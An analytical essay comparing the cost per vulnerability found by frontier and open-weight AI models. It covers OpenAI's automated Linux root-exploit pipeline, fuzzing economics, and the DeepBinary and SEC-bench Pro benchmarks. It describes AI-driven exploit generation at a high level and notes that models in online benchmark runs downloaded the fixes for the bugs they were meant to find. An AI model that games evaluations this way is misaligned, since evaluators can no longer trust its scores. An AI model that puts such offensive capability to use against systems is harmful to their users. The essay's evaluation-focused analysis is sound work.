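The largest published searches suggest that cheap models are not the better choice. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that looks for privilege-escalation bugs in the Linux kernel, which let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. A run with a specialized security model in October 2026 found 948 such bugs at an API cost of $1.2 million. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber.

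*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes how the system divides the work among several kinds of agent. Scout agents pick parts of the kernel worth examining, and analyst agents read them and flag suspicious code. Other agents then try to reproduce each suspected bug in an isolated virtual machine. If they succeed, another group tries to build an exploit that works against modern Linux defenses. The system also drafts a patch for people to review.

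The number of candidates fell at each stage. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the system began with 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them, and built 1,169 working exploits. OpenAI then compared variants and the fixes they needed, and counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities. Counting every exploit as a separate bug would have inflated the total by 23%.

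OpenAI had done a similar run in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and weaker model.

| Run | Exploitable bugs | API cost | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | about $3,100 |
| October, newer cyber model | 948 | $1.21 million | about $1,280 |

The newer model found nearly six times as many bugs for 2.4 times the money, although Linux developers had spent three more months fixing and hardening the kernel. If GPT-5.6 Sol had kept up its July rate, it would have found about 390 bugs for $1.21 million. It would probably have found fewer, because the easier bugs are found first.

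The newer model may not account for all of the improvement. OpenAI could also have improved the rest of its system between July and October, and better instructions would make the model look better than it is. The comparison also covers only two closed models from one company, and GPT-5.6 Sol was not cheap. An open-weight model might have been better value than either. If a complete run with one cost a tenth as much as the October run, it would need only 95 exploitable findings to match that run's price per bug.

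The $1,280 covers the model's work in finding, confirming, exploiting and patching a bug, but not the human review needed before the results went to the kernel's maintainers. At the end of the ten days of running and analysis, 61 of the vulnerabilities had fixes in the kernel, 43 had patches in preparation, and 299 were under public discussion, according to Radar Digital. Some of those fixes came from developers working independently of OpenAI.

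### Why the prices differ so much

A vulnerability cost $11 with GLM-5 in Gondar, up to about $500 with Mythos Preview in OpenBSD, and $1,280 in OpenAI's October run. These prices are weak evidence of which model is the best value because the searches counted different things. Gondar looked for known or planted flaws in Java and stopped once the sanitizer flagged one. The OpenBSD campaign looked for unknown bugs in a system that experts had reviewed for decades. OpenAI counted a bug only if its system could use it to take over a standard Linux machine.

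Dividing the whole October bill by the 1,724 Linux flaws that the system reproduced gives about $700 each. Confirming the bugs alone would have cost less, because the bill also includes the exploits and patches.

A stricter definition of success also changes which model is cheaper, because weak models fall further behind on harder tasks. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview produced a little over twice as many mild crashes as Claude Opus 4.6 but about 90 times as many working exploits. If both models made about the same number of exploit attempts, an Opus 4.6 attempt would have to cost no more than about 1/90 as much as a Mythos Preview attempt to match its cost per exploit. For crashes, a half or a third as much might be enough.

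## How quickly new bugs run out as spending grows

The next bug usually costs more to find than the average bug so far, because searches tend to find the easy bugs first. People who run fuzzers, which test programs with huge numbers of generated inputs, have the longest experience of this. By 2020, Google had been fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines for over three years and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in other open-source projects. As developers fixed those bugs, the same machines found fewer new ones, which raised the question of whether more machines would help.

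### What more fuzzing machines can find

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that doubling the number of machines lets a fuzzer find the same bugs in half the time, but finding more bugs in the same time requires far more machines. If going from one machine to two finds one extra bug in a day, finding two extra bugs takes four machines, three takes eight, and ten takes 1,024.

The experiments used two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on nearly 300 open-source programs and took more than four years of processor time. The largest test covered 263 programs for six hours each, with every run repeated four times. Another used 25 programs that each contain a known vulnerability, with 20 runs per program. On those 25, each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of vulnerabilities. Some programs gave even worse returns. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines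 reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight machines did.

Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by dividing the recorded times from ordinary runs, so a bug found after eight hours on one machine counted as found after one hour on eight. The first half of their result, the same bugs in half the time, follows directly from this method and is optimistic, because real machines repeat each other's work unless they share what they find. In a small test with real parallel runs, 32 fuzzers that did not share their useful inputs did little better than 32 simpler fuzzers that learned nothing from earlier inputs.

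The second half of the result holds even without perfect sharing, which would only make new bugs cheaper to find. It also applies to a single machine that runs for longer. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) describes an earlier seven-day experiment in which the amount of code fuzzers reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time.

### Why each doubling finds about the same number

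If each input has a probability p of triggering a bug, the chance of finding the bug with n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as pass@k. This chance rises from near zero when n is far below 1/p to near one when n is far above it, and most of the rise happens within a few doublings of n. Each doubling therefore mainly finds bugs whose p is near 1/n.

The number of such bugs depends on how p varies. Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 bugs and spread their probabilities evenly over 32 halvings, so that as many bugs had a chance between one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 as between one in a million and one in two million. Each doubling then yielded about 31 new bugs, however many doublings had come before. The straight lines in the real data suggest that the probabilities of real bugs are spread similarly.

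The rule fails if only one bug is left or if all the bugs are equally hard. Then doubling the inputs nearly doubles the chance of success until success becomes likely. A test on one known bug, like Heelan's test of o3, therefore makes repeated attempts look more useful than they would be in an open search, where doubling the attempts may add only a few bugs to a long list.

Diminishing returns also protect defenders who search first and fix what they find. Suppose Google increased its 25,000 machines a hundredfold, to 2.5 million, for a month and found five new critical bugs. Once developers had fixed them, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find five more.

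That protection is much weaker against an attacker with a better tool. Böhme and Falk recommend improving fuzzers over adding machines, and security researchers commenting on their findings noted that how hard a bug is to find is not fixed. For example, a fuzzer given the grammar of a file format can reach more code with a fraction of the computation. OpenAI's two searches of the Linux kernel are consistent with this advice, since the newer model found bugs at less than half the price of the older one.

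### Estimating whether the next find will be new

A tester doesn't have to know how difficulty varies to notice that a search is running dry. Suppose 40 attempts have each produced a confirmed crash, and 10 of the crashes come from bugs that appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next confirmed crash will reveal a new bug is

bugs seen exactly once / confirmed crashes = 10 / 40 = 25%.

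A crash picked at random from the 40 has a 25% chance of belonging to a bug that none of the other 39 revealed. Such a crash would have been a new discovery if it had come last, so the next crash should also have about a 25% chance of being new. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter in the textbook The Fuzzing Book, traces the method to Alan Turing's codebreaking work on the German Enigma machine.

Dividing by all attempts gives the chance that the next attempt finds a new bug. If the 40 crashes took 800 attempts, that chance is 10/800, or 1.25%. The next new bug should then take about 80 attempts, which would cost $240 at $3 each. A buyer can compare that price with the value of another bug and decide whether to continue.

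*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method to fuzzing from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In the paper's example, AFL tested an image library and looked for new paths through the code, which are much more common than bugs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once, so the next new path was expected to take about 142,000 inputs, or a minute and a half. After 24 hours, only 95 such paths remained, and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes. The time since the last discovery was a much worse guide to this wait, because it could change ten-thousandfold within minutes.

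A related formula estimates the number of unseen paths as roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of paths seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. After 12 hours, 70 paths had been seen twice and, by this estimate, the fuzzer AFL had found 77.6% of the paths it could reach. The estimated total was about 18% higher than the count after a week, when AFL had nearly stopped finding new paths. AFL found no crashes in that week.

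Both estimates depend on removing duplicates correctly. If a tester counts one bug as three because its crashes look different, some of those false bugs will appear only once, and more bugs will seem to remain than actually do. The estimates also apply only to the model, harness and program used in the search. A better model may find many new bugs after a weaker one has stopped finding them.

### How model attempts differ from fuzzing inputs

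Fuzzing inputs are cheap enough that a search can double their number many times. If AFL used one processor core in Böhme's example, a dollar would buy about 100 million inputs at the cloud price of $0.051 per core-hour, so one $3 model attempt would cost as much as 300 million inputs. By 2018, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software was generating about ten trillion inputs a day. That is about 43 doublings from a single input, compared with about ten doublings from a single run for Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD.

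Each doubling of the number of attempts costs as much as all the attempts before it. At $3 per attempt, going from 512 attempts to 1,024 costs about $1,500. Ten doublings later, the same step costs about $1.6 million. Fuzzer attempts cost far less, so someone paying for model attempts will reach a doubling they can't afford much sooner than someone running a fuzzer.

Each attempt by a model can do far more than one fuzzer input, because the model can read the code and work out what an input must contain. The FFmpeg bug that Mythos Preview found needed a video frame with more than 65,000 sections, which a fuzzer is very unlikely to produce by random changes. A model may need only a few attempts to find bugs that would take a fuzzer trillions of inputs, although each model will still find some bugs difficult.

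Modern fuzzers save inputs that reach new code and build on them, but fresh model attempts share nothing. Each has to start understanding the program from scratch, and many will find the same easy bugs. Within one attempt, however, the model can work out a file format, write test programs and reuse them for hours. A long attempt may therefore find bugs faster as it goes on, unlike a random search with unchanging odds.

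### Seven models with the same token budget

DeepBinary, the Windows benchmark, shows how models' returns change over a long search. Kim and colleagues ran each of seven models once on each of twelve Windows kernel components. Each of these 84 campaigns was one continuous search with a budget of three million output tokens, including reasoning. If a model wanted to stop early, the harness kept it working. The campaigns took about a day each on average and cost $26,000 in tokens in total. The table includes only bugs that DeepBinary's judge accepted, and it counts each bug once per model.

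| Model | Unique bugs | Found in the last million tokens | Token cost | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 43 | $4,318 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 14 | $9,788 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 1 | $4,120 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 19 | 2 | $208 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15 | 8 | $2,478 | $165 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 13 | 5 | $5,020 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0 | $92 | $23 |

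The costs leave out the judge and the test machines. Counting only bugs that still crash a newer version of Windows raises the cost per bug to $16 for DeepSeek and $94 for GPT-6 Sol.

Open-weight models were not always cheap. GLM-5.3 cost more than GPT-6 Sol and found about a ninth as many bugs. Kimi K3 cost as much per bug as Grok 4.7, a closed flagship model. The check rejected ten of Kimi's reports only because their PoCs took too long to build. If all ten were valid and distinct, counting them would lower Kimi's cost to about $99 per bug, still well above GPT-6 Sol's.

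DeepSeek's bugs cost little to find and were often serious. Nine of its 19 were in the two most severe classes, compared with 24 of GPT-6 Sol's 116. Kim and colleagues valued each bug at the maximum reward Microsoft offers for its type. On that scale, DeepSeek found about $330 worth of bugs per dollar spent and GPT-6 Sol about $70 worth.

#### Returns from each million tokens

For three of the models, Kim and colleagues report separate counts for each million tokens in a campaign. The prices in the next table are based on the assumption that each million cost a third of the total. That is close to the average across all seven models, where the first million accounted for 32% of the cost.

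| Model | First million | Second million | Third million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 bugs, $28 each | 22 bugs, $65 each | 43 bugs, $33 each |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 bugs, $7 each | 7 bugs, $10 each | 2 bugs, $35 each |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 bugs, $76 each | 6 bugs, $229 each | 1 bug, about $1,370 |

By the third million, DeepSeek's price advantage over GPT-6 Sol had disappeared. That comparison is based on only two DeepSeek bugs, and one more would have lowered its price to $23 per bug. Even so, the average of $11 per bug doesn't show what further spending in the same campaigns would have bought.

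The quality of the reports fell too. All ten of DeepSeek's reports in the first million tokens were valid new bugs, but only two of its last six were. Eleven of Grok's twelve reports in its last million tokens were invalid or duplicates. A tester who continues a search as new bugs run out therefore also has to check more bad reports.

If bugs had followed the fuzzing rule, each model would have found about 58% as many bugs in the third million tokens as in the second, because going from two million tokens to three is 58% of a doubling. That would have been about four bugs for DeepSeek, three or four for Grok and 13 for GPT-6 Sol. DeepSeek and Grok found fewer than this, while GPT-6 Sol found more than three times its expected number.

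GPT-6 Sol probably kept finding bugs because it used what it had learned earlier in each campaign. It also kept finding them in other runs, where it had better analysis tools. With IDA Pro, a disassembler that turns a finished program back into readable instructions, it averaged 46 bugs in the first million tokens and 39 in the second. With Binary Ninja, another disassembler, it averaged 41 and then 46. But those runs stopped at two million tokens, so the only evidence for the jump in the third million is a single set of twelve campaigns.

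The components still had bugs left to find when DeepSeek and Grok began finding new ones more slowly. Between January and September 2026, Microsoft fixed 228 vulnerabilities that were present in the tested versions. The PoCs from all seven models together matched only 58 of those fixes.

#### Where GPT-6 Sol's lead came from

Three components that read disk images accounted for 186 of the 248 findings. In those three, GPT-6 Sol found 99 bugs, Claude Opus 5 found 39, and DeepSeek found 11. In the other nine components, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5 found 17 each, and DeepSeek found 8.

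Assuming each model's spending was split evenly across components, GPT-6 Sol cost about $11 per bug in the disk-image components and DeepSeek about $5. In the other components, GPT-6 Sol cost about $190 per bug and DeepSeek about $20. DeepSeek's price advantage was therefore largest where both models found few bugs, although eight bugs are not many to judge by. GPT-6 Sol's strength was that it kept finding more bugs in components that had plenty.

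By contrast, the other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each found six bugs outside the disk-image components, at a cost of about $310 per bug for Kimi K3 and about $630 for GLM-5.3.

### From test runs to bugs

Counting the steps between an experiment and a bug shows where a weaker model loses ground. Kim and colleagues define a test run as one command executed on the target machine or one specially made disk image attached to it. For any model,

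unique bugs = test runs × crashes per run × unique bugs per crash.

This is true by definition because the runs and crashes cancel out. For GPT-6 Sol, it gives 13,283 × (431/13,283) × (116/431) = 116. For GLM-5.3, it gives about 12,600 × (76/12,600) × (13/76) = 13.

| Model | Test runs | Crashes per 100 runs | Unique bugs per 100 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 13,283 | 3.2 | 27 |
| GLM-5.3 | about 12,600 | 0.6 | 17 |
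| Grok 4.7 | about 1,400 | 4.0 | 45 |

GLM-5.3 made nearly as many test runs as GPT-6 Sol, so the number of runs doesn't explain its result. Its runs caused crashes less than a fifth as often. If it had matched GPT-6 Sol's crash rate and still reported the same number of bugs per crash, it would have reported about 70 bugs. Grok had the highest crash rate but made few test runs because it mostly read code.

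Running a weak model more times doesn't improve its crash rate, and the number of unique bugs per crash falls as more crashes come from known bugs. Even if that number stayed the same, GLM-5.3 would need about nine times as many runs to match GPT-6 Sol, at a cost of nearly $45,000. DeepSeek would need about six times as many, for roughly $1,300. GPT-6 Sol cost $4,318, so DeepSeek's unique bugs per crash could fall by about two thirds before it became the more expensive choice.

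#### Reading the right function is not enough

Reading more code did not help much either. Across the 84 campaigns, the number of bugs a model found had almost no correlation with the number of functions it inspected (−0.04) and a weak correlation with the number of test runs (0.29).

The findings came from 154 faulty functions. GLM-5.3 inspected at least 113 of them and reported bugs in 13. Claude Opus 5 inspected fewer, at least 90, but reported bugs in 52. Opus 5 was therefore much more likely to report a confirmed bug after inspecting a faulty function.

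Kim and colleagues use the term "zero-days" for the 110 findings that still crash the newer version of Windows. The same pattern appears in 77 of them, which at least one other model missed despite having inspected the faulty function. The inspection counts don't show whether those models failed to recognize the bug or suspected it but failed to cause a crash. Either way, a harness that only directs a weak model to more functions would not have solved the problem.

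### One long campaign or many fresh starts

The seven-model comparison does not directly test repeated attempts, because each model had one campaign per component, and even a three-million-token campaign is a single long attempt. A model that starts again loses what it has learned, but also any mistaken idea that kept it from finding a bug. DeepSeek may have slowed down because it had found most of the bugs it could, or because each campaign had got stuck. Three fresh campaigns of one million tokens might have found more bugs than one of three million, or just the same ten each time.

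The ten extra runs of GPT-6 Sol, each with a budget of two million tokens per campaign, come closest to such a test. Of the 76 zero-days they added, 58 were each found in only one run.

The Good-Turing reasoning also applies to whole runs. Removing one of the ten runs at random would lose 5.8 of those 58 bugs on average, so one more run should add about six new ones. At $2,750 per run, each new bug would cost about $470, five times what a zero-day cost in GPT-6 Sol's first run. New bugs were getting more expensive but were far from running out. The different tools probably helped by making the runs more varied.

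No similar data exist for a cheap model, but GPT-6 Sol's runs allow a rough estimate. The ten runs, together with its first run cut off at two million tokens, found 125 different zero-days, a little over four times the average for a single run. The money spent on GPT-6 Sol's original campaigns would pay for about 20 full runs of DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's runs overlapped to the same degree, and each doubling of the number of runs added about the same number of bugs, 20 runs would find roughly 95 different bugs, compared with GPT-6 Sol's 116.

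DeepSeek could do considerably worse than this if it keeps finding the same bugs, and its slowdown in the third million tokens might be a sign that it would. It could also do better if a fresh start helps it more than it helps GPT-6 Sol. Its count of 19 bugs is uncertain too, because it comes from one run. GPT-6 Sol's totals from repeated runs with the same tools differed by up to 21% of their average. Running DeepSeek 20 times on the same components would show how many bugs it can find in these twelve targets with repeated attempts. The tokens would cost about $4,200, and someone would have to check nearly 500 reports.

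## Bugs that more attempts do not reach

The estimate for 20 runs of DeepSeek assumes that more runs will keep finding new bugs. That assumption fails if there are some bugs the model can't find at all. People publicly disagreed about this in 2026. Some think enough spending will find almost any bug, while others think a weaker model will miss certain bugs however often it tries.

### The case for spending more

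The April 2026 essay *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* compares security to cryptocurrency mining. A miner looks for a number whose hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, meets a condition such as starting with 20 zeros in binary. Nobody knows a shortcut, so miners try one number after another. With 20 zeros, each try has about a one-in-a-million chance of success, so about three million tries give any miner a 95% chance. The miner who can pay for the most tries has the advantage. The essay argues that defenders similarly must spend more tokens finding the holes in a system than attackers will spend exploiting them.

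If so, widely used open-source software could become safer than code a company writes for itself, because many companies would pay to search it for bugs. Developers might also end each project with automated attacks that continue until the budget runs out.

The essay's evidence comes from The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

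AISI's earlier *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found the same pattern. Older models stopped improving early, but models from November 2025 onward benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

These results don't show that spending more will find any bug. The simulated network has a planned route for the attacker and no active defenders, so getting through it is a different task from finding an unknown bug in well-tested code. The extra tokens also made single attempts longer rather than adding new ones. Success rose by about the same amount with each doubling of tokens, much as it does with each doubling of machines in fuzzing. AISI's curves look steady because they use a logarithmic scale for tokens, so they don't support the essay's claim that there are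 no diminishing returns.

The essay's price of $12,500 per Mythos Preview attempt, or $125 per million tokens, also looks too high. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a run of the same length at roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Most tokens in such a run are probably earlier text that the model rereads, which is billed at a discount. Mythos Preview costs more per token than Opus, but a run is unlikely to cost 147 times as much.

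### Sanfilippo's objection

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, argues in his antirez blog post *AI cybersecurity is not proof of work* that finding bugs is different from searching for a hash. A hash search succeeds with enough work because each new number has the same small chance of being a solution. But a model that keeps reading the same code has a limited number of distinct lines of reasoning. Random choices lead early attempts down different lines, and later attempts mostly repeat them. After that, the model's intelligence limits what it can find, however many more attempts it makes. Sanfilippo concludes that better models, and earlier access to them, will matter more than computing power.

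His example is the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in one of about a thousand runs. It concerns selective acknowledgements, or SACK, the messages in which one computer tells another which ranges of data have arrived. Three conditions have to come together:

1. The code doesn't check where a range starts. This seems harmless, because the code does check that the start comes before the end.
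2. A calculation can overflow, which means that a number becomes too large for its storage and wraps around to a wrong value.
3. The program can then enter a branch of code that relies on a list entry that doesn't exist.

None of these causes a crash alone. Finding the bug requires working out how the missing check allows the overflow and how the overflow leads to the wrong branch.

Sanfilippo tried this with weak models and recommends that doubters test GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. He found that weak models report the missing check or the overflow without understanding why the combination is dangerous. He thinks they are guessing because the code resembles familiar kinds of bug. Stronger models guess less, so they are less likely to report a bug here unless they are strong enough to see the real one. The number of reports would therefore fall and then rise as models improve.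 Ranking models by their number of reports would put a weak model above a mid-strength one, although neither had found the bug.

Other tests gave different results. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that a small open-weight model found the core of the bug when the relevant code was picked out for it. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* identifies that model as GPT-OSS-120B. It also reports that when the security firm Vidoc ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 three times each, Opus reproduced the bug every time and GPT-5.4 never did. Both were flagship models at the time, so the "intelligence" that limits a search may differ from one kind of bug to another.

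### Never and almost never

The claim that a weak model will never find the bug is probably too strong. A model picks tokens partly at random, so almost any chain of reasoning has some chance of appearing, unless the software discards unlikely tokens. But that chance may be too small to be useful. If one attempt in ten million succeeds and each attempt costs ten cents, finding the bug costs $1 million on average.

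It's impossible to tell from failures alone whether a model has a tiny chance of finding a bug or none, as with Sonnet 3.5 in Heelan's test. GPT-5.4's three failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 63%.

A crash check would make Sanfilippo's experiment more informative, because his evidence is what the models wrote about the code. A PoC for the SACK bug has to meet all three conditions at once, so a model that only guessed at the overflow would usually fail.

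But a crash check also accepts PoCs found by luck. A model that flags the missing check as a possible bug could try hundreds of inputs and hit the crash without understanding it, which would be just as useful to someone who only wants the bug. Sanfilippo's argument leaves out this trial and error, though it probably wouldn't help much with the SACK bug. An input that meets only two of the conditions causes no crash, so the model gets little indication that it is close.

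### Failed PoCs in SEC-bench Pro

Settling the dispute requires evidence from more than one bug. *SEC-bench Pro* tests models on 344 known bugs in the Linux kernel and two JavaScript engines, Chrome's V8 and Firefox's SpiderMonkey. Each model is given the type of bug and the source files to review, and has one 90-minute attempt per bug to produce a PoC. The grader runs the PoC on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions, and a language model judges whether it triggers the intended bug. The table shows the totals after human reviewers corrected the judge's mistakes.

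| Model | Bugs solved, of 344 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 134 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 31% |
| GLM-5 (open-weight) | 13 | 3.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 8 | 2.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (open-weight) | 2 | 0.6% |

If every bug were equally hard, GLM-5 would need about 23 attempts per bug to match a single attempt by GPT-5.5. But GLM-5 may find a few bugs on every attempt and never find the rest, which would be an extreme version of the half-and-half example. One attempt per bug isn't enough to tell which is true.

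The failed PoCs are a better clue. Only 0.4% of those from open-weight models crashed the target in the wrong place or the wrong way, compared with 6.5% from closed models. Such a crash may be a near miss, and a model with many near misses would probably succeed sometimes if it tried again. The open-weight models had almost none, which fits Sanfilippo's view.

Some of this difference comes from the models' working habits. GPT-5.5 tested its ideas privately and submitted only the promising ones, so it submitted 100 PoCs for V8 while Opus 4.6 submitted 927. On SpiderMonkey, 37.3% of GPT-5.5's failed PoCs crashed in the wrong place or way, compared with 3.6% of Opus 4.6's. In V8, 99.1% of Opus 4.6's failed PoCs caused no crash, yet it solved 23 bugs. A model with few near misses may therefore still be able to solve bugs.

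The open-weight models rarely used their full 90 minutes, so a longer limit alone would have changed little. They also averaged 7.2 million tokens and 102 tool calls per bug, about a third as many as the closed models. They may have had nothing left to try, or they may have stopped too early. If they stopped too early, a harness that makes them continue could help. DeepBinary's harness made models continue, but GLM-5.3 still inspected many faulty functions without reporting a bug.

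The open-weight models also ran in a general-purpose agent program, OpenCode, while the closed models ran in their developers' own agent programs. A better agent program for the open-weight models might therefore have narrowed the gap.

Short attempts made the open-weight models cheap to run but expensive per success. GLM-5 cost more than $450 for each V8 bug it solved, although that figure is based on only two successes. Across all three targets, GPT-5.5 cost about $19 per solved bug and Opus 4.6 about $72.

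### Limits that later models passed

A model's successor may find bugs that the earlier model could not. Kimi K2.6 solved 12 of 103 V8 bugs in the first edition of SEC-bench Pro, from May 2026, while the older Kimi K2.5 solved two V8 bugs in the later edition. The two sets of bugs may differ, but GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored almost the same on V8 in both editions, so most of the gain probably came from the model. GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6 also solved each of K2.6's 12 bugs, so the open-weight model was catching up with the stronger models rather than finding bugs they had missed.

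Frontier scores have risen too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports SEC-bench Pro scores of 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra, well above GPT-5.5's 58%. OpenAI gives each model's best score at any effort setting, so part of the rise may come from how OpenAI ran the test. *GPT-6 Astra* lists no score for an open-weight model.

Newer models may also have seen the fixes for old bugs during training. To address this, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench, a test of turning known bugs into working attacks, using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new version may simply be harder, but high scores on old bugs are still weak evidence of what a model would find in unfamiliar code.

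AISI's simulated attacks are harder to look up, and newer models have succeeded there too where earlier ones failed. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. A newer version completed it in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

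Open-weight models have also improved. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, stalled after step 11 of The Last Ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, released a month later, averaged 17 steps and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 was also the first open-weight model to solve any challenge in its CyScenarioBench suite.

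But on the hardest part of ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

Frontier models also fail on the hardest challenges in FrontierCyber, a test on real software and hardware that may require models to discover new vulnerabilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

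#### How many attempts replace a better model?

The reverse-engineering test SRE-Bench gives a rough idea of how many attempts it takes to match a better model. Models must work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 68.7% within four. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% with one attempt.

If all the tasks had been equally hard for Sol, four attempts would have solved about 96% of them. The actual gain was much smaller because Sol kept failing on the same tasks. Going from one attempt to four added 12.8 points, or 6.4 points per doubling. At that rate, Sol would need about 32 attempts per task to match one attempt by Astra. It would need more if its remaining failures include tasks it almost never solves.

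### How to look for a ceiling

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has reached a ceiling can start by checking whether its results still improve near the end of the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare the success rate at the full token budget, y(cap), with the rate at half the budget:

growth = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

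The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If success rises from 40% to 43% over the last doubling of tokens, growth is about 10 points. Growth below 1 point counts as a plateau, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

By this measure, none of the ten models tested on 71 security challenges had plateaued at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, two of five models had plateaued before 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have lacked the skill to get further, while Mythos Preview probably plateaued because it had already completed most of the steps.

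A plateau can also come from the test setup, such as a cap on the number of steps or poor handling of long records. Before attributing the plateau to the model, an evaluator should change the harness and see whether the curve rises again. Varying how the tokens are split between attempts also helps. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading a fixed budget over several shorter attempts helped most on question answering and least on tasks where a model works in a persistent environment, such as repairing software. Bug finding resembles software repair in this respect, so many short attempts may hit a limit that fewer long ones would not.

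One way to choose how long an attempt should run is to calculate the cost per success at several token limits. AISI and Irregular found that this cost first falls, because very short attempts rarely succeed, and then rises as failed attempts continue without progress. The limit with the lowest cost suggests when to abandon an attempt and start a new one.

#### Counting rare successes

McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if it succeeds in at least two of five attempts, which excludes lucky successes. By this measure, newer models could reach more tasks in all six benchmarks analyzed. But someone who plans hundreds of attempts wants to count lucky successes too. A model with a 5% chance of finding a bug on each attempt would fail the two-in-five standard about 98% of the time, but it would have a 95% chance of finding the bug at least once in 59 attempts. With a reliable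 crash check, one confirmed finding shows that the bug is within reach.

If a model never succeeds, partial progress can show where it gets stuck. ExploitBench, for example, records milestones from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash up to gaining full control. Suppose a model reaches the right code in half its attempts, understands the bug in 2% of those, and builds a working PoC in 10% of the cases it understands. Its overall success rate is 0.1%, so 100 attempts would have a 90% chance of producing no working PoC. A tester could measure the last step separately by giving the model a correct explanation of the bug. If the model still never builds a working PoC, finding the bug more often won't help.

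#### A test with equal money

A buyer only needs to know whether the weak model is worse value, and a simple test can show this without proving that the weak model's success rate is zero. The tester works out how much to spend on the strong model for a 95% chance of finding a particular bug, then spends the same amount on the weak model.

Suppose the strong model needs six attempts at $5 each to have about a 95% chance of finding a bug. The same $30 buys 150 attempts with the weak model at 20 cents each. If the weak model were equally good value, those attempts would also have about a 95% chance of finding the bug, so 150 failures would be strong evidence that it is worse value for that bug. The tester still wouldn't know whether the weak model's success rate is zero or just very low, but the buying decision would be the same.

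The test has to cover many bugs, chosen before anyone sees the weak model's results. Ideally, those bugs became public after the models' training ended. The test also has to run offline. Records from SEC-bench Pro's online runs show models opening or downloading the fixes for bugs they were supposed to find. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks with internet access and 106 in the final offline runs, but the grading also changed between the two, so internet access may not explain the whole difference.

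## How much help the weaker model was given

The best-known claims that a cheap model matched Mythos Preview come from an easier kind of test, in which testers checked whether cheaper models could find several bugs whose details Anthropic had already published. Rediscovering a bug can show that a weak model understands it, but the testers already know the answer and may reveal part of it to the model. Five questions help to grade the result.

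1. Did the model see one function, one file or the whole codebase? A function is a named block of code, often a few dozen lines long, while an operating system has millions of lines.
2. Did the prompt name the type of bug or hint at the cause?
3. Could the model have read about the bug during training?
4. How many false reports came with the correct one?
5. Did the model produce a PoC that crashed the program?

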